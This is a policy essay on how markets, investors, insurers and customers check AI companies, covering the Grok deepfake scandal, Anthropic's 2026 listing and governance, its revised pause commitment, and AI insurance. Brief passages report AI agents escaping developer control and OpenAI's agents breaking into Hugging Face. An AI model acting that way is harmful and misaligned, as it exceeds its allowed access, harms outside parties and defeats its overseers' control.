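Market incentives probably helped cause the Grok scandal. xAI had advertised a "spicy mode" for Grok's image and video generator. Vergnolle argues that the companies left out guardrails for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, and links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. Nobody has proved that suspicion. The customers were the people making the images. Most of the people in the photographs weren't choosing the product or paying for it, so the harm to them was largely an externality.

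Advertisers and payment companies could have changed that by leaving voluntarily. In the most serious cases, British law also lets Ofcom ask a court to make them withdraw from a platform, so market pressure can be imposed as a legal sanction.

Small sites may need enforcement more than X does. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to such content, including about one in six of the women. For 22 members, they found pages with links to AI image tools beside the member's portrait or biography. Most of the harm was on small sites, often offshore, which escape the strictest European duties. Shultz and colleagues therefore want legal duties for app stores, payment providers and web hosts, because a site with no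 office in Europe may still need card payments from European customers.

### Why the companies moved quickly, and what frontier AI lacks

The images already broke laws in many countries, so officials didn't have to define a new offence. Britain had required platforms to deal with illegal content since March 2025. The families suing Character.AI and the states suing over Grok also used general laws. By contrast, a developer that runs a poor biosecurity test may have broken no law until someone is hurt.

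Anyone with an account could also reproduce the evidence by typing a request to Grok. The same test showed whether a fix worked, so X couldn't satisfy critics with a policy document. Outsiders can't test a model that a developer uses only internally. California had to subpoena OpenAI to learn how often the company had lost control of its agents. Even with a public model, few people have the expertise to check whether it gives correct instructions for making a pathogen, and publishing the proof could be dangerous.

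The third advantage was that a government could block Grok within its own borders, which is quick and easy to reverse. If a country supplies 5 percent of a company's annual revenue, a one-month block costs the company about 0.4 percent of that revenue. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is at most half that share.

Blocking a chatbot also punishes people who did nothing wrong, and a government could use the same power against speech it dislikes. Musk has said Grok's critics want an "excuse for censorship". That complaint is weak when the images show child abuse, but it would deserve more attention if an official blocked a chatbot over its political answers. Britain's requirement that a court find a block proportionate is a sensible protection.

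A national block does little to reduce the danger from a model running on its developer's own computers. Indonesia could keep its citizens from using a model, but it couldn't stop engineers in San Francisco from testing it without monitoring, and a pathogen designed with the model would cross the border anyway. The EU could still use the threat of a block as leverage because its market is so large. A developer would have to let inspectors into its laboratory or give up its European customers.

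## Investors, insurers and customers as a check on AI companies

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) on 19 November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). An IPO is a better test of investor pressure than ordinary trading, because the company itself receives the money. Investors who doubted Anthropic's safety work could have withheld that money or asked for something in return. Anthropic also presents itself as an unusually careful developer, and campaigners spent weeks telling investors that it wasn't. If investors consider safety when valuing any AI company, this IPO had a good chance of showing it.

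### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Public benefit corporation status lets directors delay a model at shareholders' expense but doesn't require them to. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*, reports experts' view that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Under Delaware law, owning $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation is enough to sue over how directors balance shareholders' interests with the public's. But courts defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest, and people harmed by a model can't bring such a suit unless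 they also own shares.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to give Anthropic's public purpose some force. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They elect four of its seven directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The company's five classes of shares divide the rest of the power.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
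|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects most directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Public investors in Anthropic can't elect any directors if the founders vote together, but they could have influence if the founders disagree. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), when most of the remaining founders can't agree, the votes of their special share generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

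The economic case for shareholder votes depends on the votes binding the company. At Anthropic, they bind it only when the founders agree. The founders can therefore resist investor pressure, whether investors want the company to move faster or to be more careful about safety.

The trust is also limited because its trustees don't run the company or set its strategy, so they influence a release mainly through the directors they choose. They may also lack technical depth. Kingston, a business ethics professor, counted three trustees in 2026, including the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and thought they represented foreign policy and economic disruption better than the risk of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can take expert advice, but they need to know when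 to ask for it.

### Ending the trust, or enforcing it

Anthropic's shareholders may be able to remove its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time.

Gioino (2026) reports in *Harvard Law* that the legal scholar Jesse Fried regards this as the feature that makes the trust workable. Fried expects trustees to back down if investors strongly oppose their plans, because the trustees don't want to lose their positions. That may reassure investors, but it makes the trust weakest when safety would cost shareholders a great deal.

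The listing seems to have changed who holds this power. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Outside investors have less than half of the general votes, so they probably can't abolish the trust without the founders' support. The danger that they will do so is smaller than it was, but the trust now depends more on the people it is supposed to oversee.

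Investors who think Anthropic is ignoring the trust would also struggle to enforce it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that an outside shareholder or group must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power for a year before suing, and keep that stake throughout the case. If the shares that count are worth $700 billion, the group needs $70 billion of them. Nobody who first bought in the listing could qualify before November 2027. Anthropic, the trustees and the founders' company have separate rights to enforce the trust, but an outsider would be most likely to want to sue when all of them had failed to act.

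### The promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework behind its reputation for caution. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, summarised the original policy as a promise to stop building models if Anthropic believed their abilities had exceeded its ability to control them. The new version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

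Anthropic's reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said at the time that stopping would not help anyone if rivals kept going. On this view, a pause by a careful developer lets less careful ones set the pace. The company has kept to that position. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

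The revised policy still limits what managers can do. Sharma explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to dangers other developers have already created, the board and the trust must both approve the report. That argument is the excuse a company in a race would be most tempted to use. The rule requires more people to agree, but it doesn't set a level of danger at which they must refuse.

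Competition for customers and investment therefore seems to have weakened a safety commitment, as the model of two racing developers predicted. Anthropic filed confidentially for its IPO on 1 June, more than three months after the change, and the public record doesn't show whether anyone asked for the change with the IPO in mind.

If a company's only sincere objection to pausing is that it would pause alone, it should support a rule that binds every company. Anthropic's record on this is disputed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for an industry-wide slowdown, according to Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, accuses the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Both could be true, since a company can want a joint slowdown and still oppose particular clauses. Anthropic's position on a specific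 bill with real costs, such as California's SB 27, would be better evidence of its sincerity than a general call for a slowdown.

### The letters and the statement

In September, SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, asked Anthropic to delay its IPO because of safety concerns (*SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*). On 15 October, news broke that Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, had written to Amodei with the same request, citing safety and security.

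SOC then appealed to the banks. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* lists letters of 21 October asking Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley to postpone the sale, and a letter of 10 November urging prospective investors to be cautious. The banks were a sensible target because a large share sale needs them and investors can sue them over a misleading prospectus, but they also stood to earn fees if the sale went ahead.

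These letters asked for changes in conduct, which is more than most investors ask of AI companies. Even so, delaying a listing would not necessarily have delayed a model or lengthened its testing. The climate letter that persuaded some companies in Heeb and Kölbel's trial asked for one specific, easy step and threatened exclusion from an index. Here, the main threat was that some investors would not buy shares, but others were eager to buy them instead.

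Criticism peaked on 18 November, the day before trading began, when the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short public declaration. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

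The signers included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*. The economist Oliver Hart, who co-authored the model in which shareholders achieve more by voting than by selling, also signed. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

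The statement didn't name a safeguard for Anthropic to add, and accelerationists and safety researchers were unlikely to have agreed on one. It could damage the company's reputation, but it gave managers no obvious way to repair that damage by changing a test or a release.

### Whether buyers put a price on safety

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the range it had proposed, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr (2026), *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*). The shares opened at $111.50 the next day (Constantin (2026), *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On the second day of trading, they fell almost to $83 before closing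 at $88.91 (Zinner (2026), *Anthropic After the IPO*).

These prices rule out a boycott large enough to matter, but investors may still have considered safety, because a share price combines everything buyers expect, including sales, costs, competition and future laws. Nobody can observe what investors would have paid for Anthropic shares with a stricter pause policy or without the letters.

The timing is also bad for an event study. Anthropic set its offering price on the day the statement appeared, after the banks had collected orders, and there was no public share price from the day before. The first-day rise doesn't help much either, because new shares in the United States have on average risen by nearly a fifth on their first day.

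Some of the buyers had other reasons to invest. Zinner reports that Google invested about $10 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, and both supply Anthropic. A supplier earns money when Anthropic buys more equipment, so it may want the shares regardless of what it thinks of Anthropic's biosecurity tests.

Investors should care about some AI risks for purely selfish reasons. Suppose they want a 9 percent return from a company and expect its cash flow to grow 5 percent a year. They would value it at 25 times next year's cash flow, which is 1 divided by the 4 percent difference. If they came to believe there was a 1 percent chance each year that an accident or a government ban would wipe the company out, the difference would rise to about 5 percent and the multiple would fall to 20. The company would lose a fifth of its value, or $300 billion at Anthropic's offer price. A developer that persuaded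 investors it had halved that risk could gain well over $100 billion.

The increase in a company's value from halving its risk is a far bigger incentive than any fine in SB 53, but investors would have to tell whether the risk had halved, mostly from the company's own reports. The judgment-proof problem also applies, since shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth.

The prospectus is indirect evidence of what Anthropic thought investors wanted. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz, who read it closely, concluded that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, while presenting AI that improves AI as the core of its plan. If Anthropic had expected investors to pay extra for caution, it would have had good reason to advertise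 those sacrifices. Lawyers also shape such documents to avoid promises that shareholders could sue over, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Now that the shares trade daily, researchers will be able to test more reliably how investors respond to safety news. If Anthropic delays a model after a bad safety result, for example, researchers can see how investors react, though they would have to separate the effect of the safety result from the effect of the delay.

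### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic told Nolan that it wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that a careful developer can succeed commercially and gets companies to compete on safety. In September, after a researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, Anthropic said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

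This argument has some support. The experts who graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first, and the company has built a business worth more than a trillion dollars. Rivals also published safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own in 2023. But Anthropic's top grade was only a C+, and frameworks are among the easiest things to copy. The argument would be stronger if a competitor had lengthened its safety tests to win back customers from Anthropic.

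Anthropic also argues that less careful companies would take its place if it held back. That may be right, but the argument can justify almost any release as long as another company is slightly less careful. Anthropic seems to see this danger too, since the board and the trust must approve such reasoning.

The money from the listing could encourage or discourage safety measures. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If it paid that evenly over five years, a 90-day halt to all sales would leave it with about $39 billion in computing bills and no revenue, so delaying a major model would be expensive.

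But Anthropic can now afford such a halt. It had $131 billion before the listing, by Mowshowitz's account, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together, these sums would cover those bills six times over, so lack of cash would be a poor reason to rush a release in 2027. Sharma recommends that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, so that nobody discovers during a dispute that the company can't afford it.

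### When safety-minded directors lost

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety, against the wishes of people with a financial stake in the company. The directors had the legal authority to do so and no duty to maximise profits.

Gioino recounts that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many had a financial interest in Altman's return, because a planned sale of their shares was in doubt. Microsoft and other investors also pressed for his return. Altman was back within days, and the directors most concerned about safety left the board.

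The episode shows that a formal power to overrule investors is of little use if the staff can leave and take the company's value with them. It is less clear that it was a defeat for safety, as most accounts treat it. The directors explained themselves badly, and it's unclear whether they had a specific dangerous practice in mind. Employees may have been loyal to Altman or angry at the process.

Gioino explains that Fried and Idan Reiter found a similar pattern at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Its independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, they refused to renew the licence of its Israeli partner. Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the following months, and several American states sold pension fund holdings in the company. In 2022, Unilever gave the partner a permanent right to sell the ice cream, against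 the directors' wishes.

OpenAI's current structure looks stronger on paper. Since October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has appointed every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto decisions. But nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and Fried points out that Altman chose the current board. An agreement with state attorneys general, which the 2023 board did not have, requires the Foundation to focus on safety. Fried suspects that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if it gets in the way of a successful listing.

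### Shareholder votes at the technology giants

Most AI proposals that investors have put to a vote at large technology companies are requests for a report. In 2024, requests for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation received about 18 percent of the votes at Alphabet and 17 percent at Meta.

Those figures understate support among outside investors, because Alphabet's founders control about 51 percent of its votes and Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent of Meta's. If the founders voted against the proposals and all other shareholders voted, roughly 37 percent of the other votes at Alphabet and 44 percent at Meta were in favor. Outside investors could not have passed the proposals at either company without the founders' support, even if they had all voted in favor.

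Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling founder, so their shareholders could win such a vote, but they haven't come close. At Microsoft, a proposal for a similar misinformation report got 21 percent of the vote in December 2023. At Amazon, a 2024 proposal to create a board committee on AI got about 10 percent. The committee would have changed how the company makes decisions, and investors might be less willing to interfere with management than to ask for information. The comparison is rough because the two companies have different shareholders.

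A shareholder vote can influence managers even when the proposal fails, but it is hard to trace a change in conduct to one. Microsoft published its first annual report on responsible AI five months after its shareholders voted, but it had already promised the White House such a report in July 2023.

Fewer shareholder proposals now reach a vote. In November 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped giving substantive answers to most companies that wanted to leave a proposal off the ballot. Companies can therefore exclude proposals with less risk that the regulator will object, though shareholders can still sue.

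Investors can also apply pressure outside the annual meeting. A group managing $1.15 trillion in assets pressed Alphabet over how governments use its AI. That total covers everything these investors manage, not only their Alphabet shares. If 3 percent of it were in Alphabet, they would own about $35 billion of shares, less than 1 percent of a company worth $4 trillion. As with Anthropic's critics, their influence depends on whether managers are persuaded by their argument or fear the publicity.

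On 30 November 2026, SOC Investment Group announced proposals of a different kind, which ask Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to report on the returns from their AI spending. SOC complains that none of them has disclosed its AI revenue or how much revenue it would need to earn a competitive return.

This is a reasonable request from a shareholder, and the same organisation had just tried to postpone Anthropic's listing over safety. But such a report would show the revenue lost to a five-week safety delay and not the harm the delay prevented. Managers who must defend their returns every year may cut testing that outsiders can't see. Alternatively, if the figures are poor, investors might demand less spending on data centres, which would slow the race for everyone.

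### What insurers exclude and what they test

Insurers have responded to AI partly by refusing to cover it. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, has offered insurers clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability coverage.

Insurance clauses that exclude AI-related claims mostly affect the thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI. A retailer whose chatbot gives dangerous advice may have to pay the damages itself. The exclusion can still improve practice by giving the retailer a reason to test the chatbot or make its supplier accept liability. But it may have no effect if the retailer never reads the clause or couldn't pay a large claim anyway.

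Other insurers sell cover for AI but examine the system first. Armilla, a Canadian company working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 for losses from underperforming AI tools. It assesses a model before agreeing to cover it. The policy could pay if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, likewise combines insurance with tests against its own safety standard.

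Insurance is a more promising check than an audit the client pays for, because an insurer that approves a bad chatbot has to pay the claim. The main limit is what the policies cover. Accuracy is much easier to measure than the risk that a model will help someone make a pathogen, and a policy with a maximum payout gives the insurer little reason to worry about losses far above that maximum.

Frontier developers have bought only modest amounts of insurance. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors that year cost five times as much. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $300 million in just over two days, so it could manage without such a policy if an insurer threatened to withdraw it.

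The law could give insurers more influence by requiring developers to carry much more insurance, as Shavell proposed. Insurers would need access to a developer's tests and release decisions, and they would have a financial reason to examine them carefully. They might also refuse to offer the insurance at any price, and the requirement would then work as a ban.

### What customers pay for

Large customers can more easily ask for specific safeguards than investors can, because they can write them into a contract. Sharma advises companies that buy AI to demand notice when promised protections change, a right to have problems fixed and, where possible, a right to end the contract. Such terms would have been useful in February, when Anthropic changed its pause commitment. They would turn a voluntary policy into an enforceable promise, though each buyer would probably negotiate hardest over its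 own data and systems.

Governments also buy AI, and their requirements depend on who is in office. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order shows that a buyer can make a developer's behavior a condition of sale, but this condition had little to do with catastrophic risk.

In early 2026, the Defense Department used its power as a customer to push for fewer restrictions. It wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on barring their use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop these limits, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to military contractors and a contract worth up to $200 million.

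Keeping those limits was a substantive measure that required a real sacrifice, and some consumers rewarded it. Within days, Anthropic's Claude app rose to first in Apple's American app store. This is probably the clearest case of people choosing an AI product because of a developer's principles. But the dispute was front-page news, the limits were easy to understand, and the app was free to try, so a company that quietly doubles its testing time can't expect the same response.

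Business customers seem to choose mainly for reasons other than safety. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months, but Mowshowitz says the company struggled relative to OpenAI. He blames several of its models that users disliked, the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and problems with how Anthropic's Fable model retains data. Buyers had reason to notice the data retention, since it puts them at risk.

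OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same quarter. If many businesses had been ready to leave a developer over an attack on an outsider, Anthropic should have gained ground, because it was the obvious alternative. Other factors may have hidden a small shift, such as the government's withdrawal of two Anthropic models, which lasted until the quarter began, and contracts that customers couldn't end immediately. A survey asking companies that changed supplier that autumn what they had compared beforehand would show whether they considered safety.
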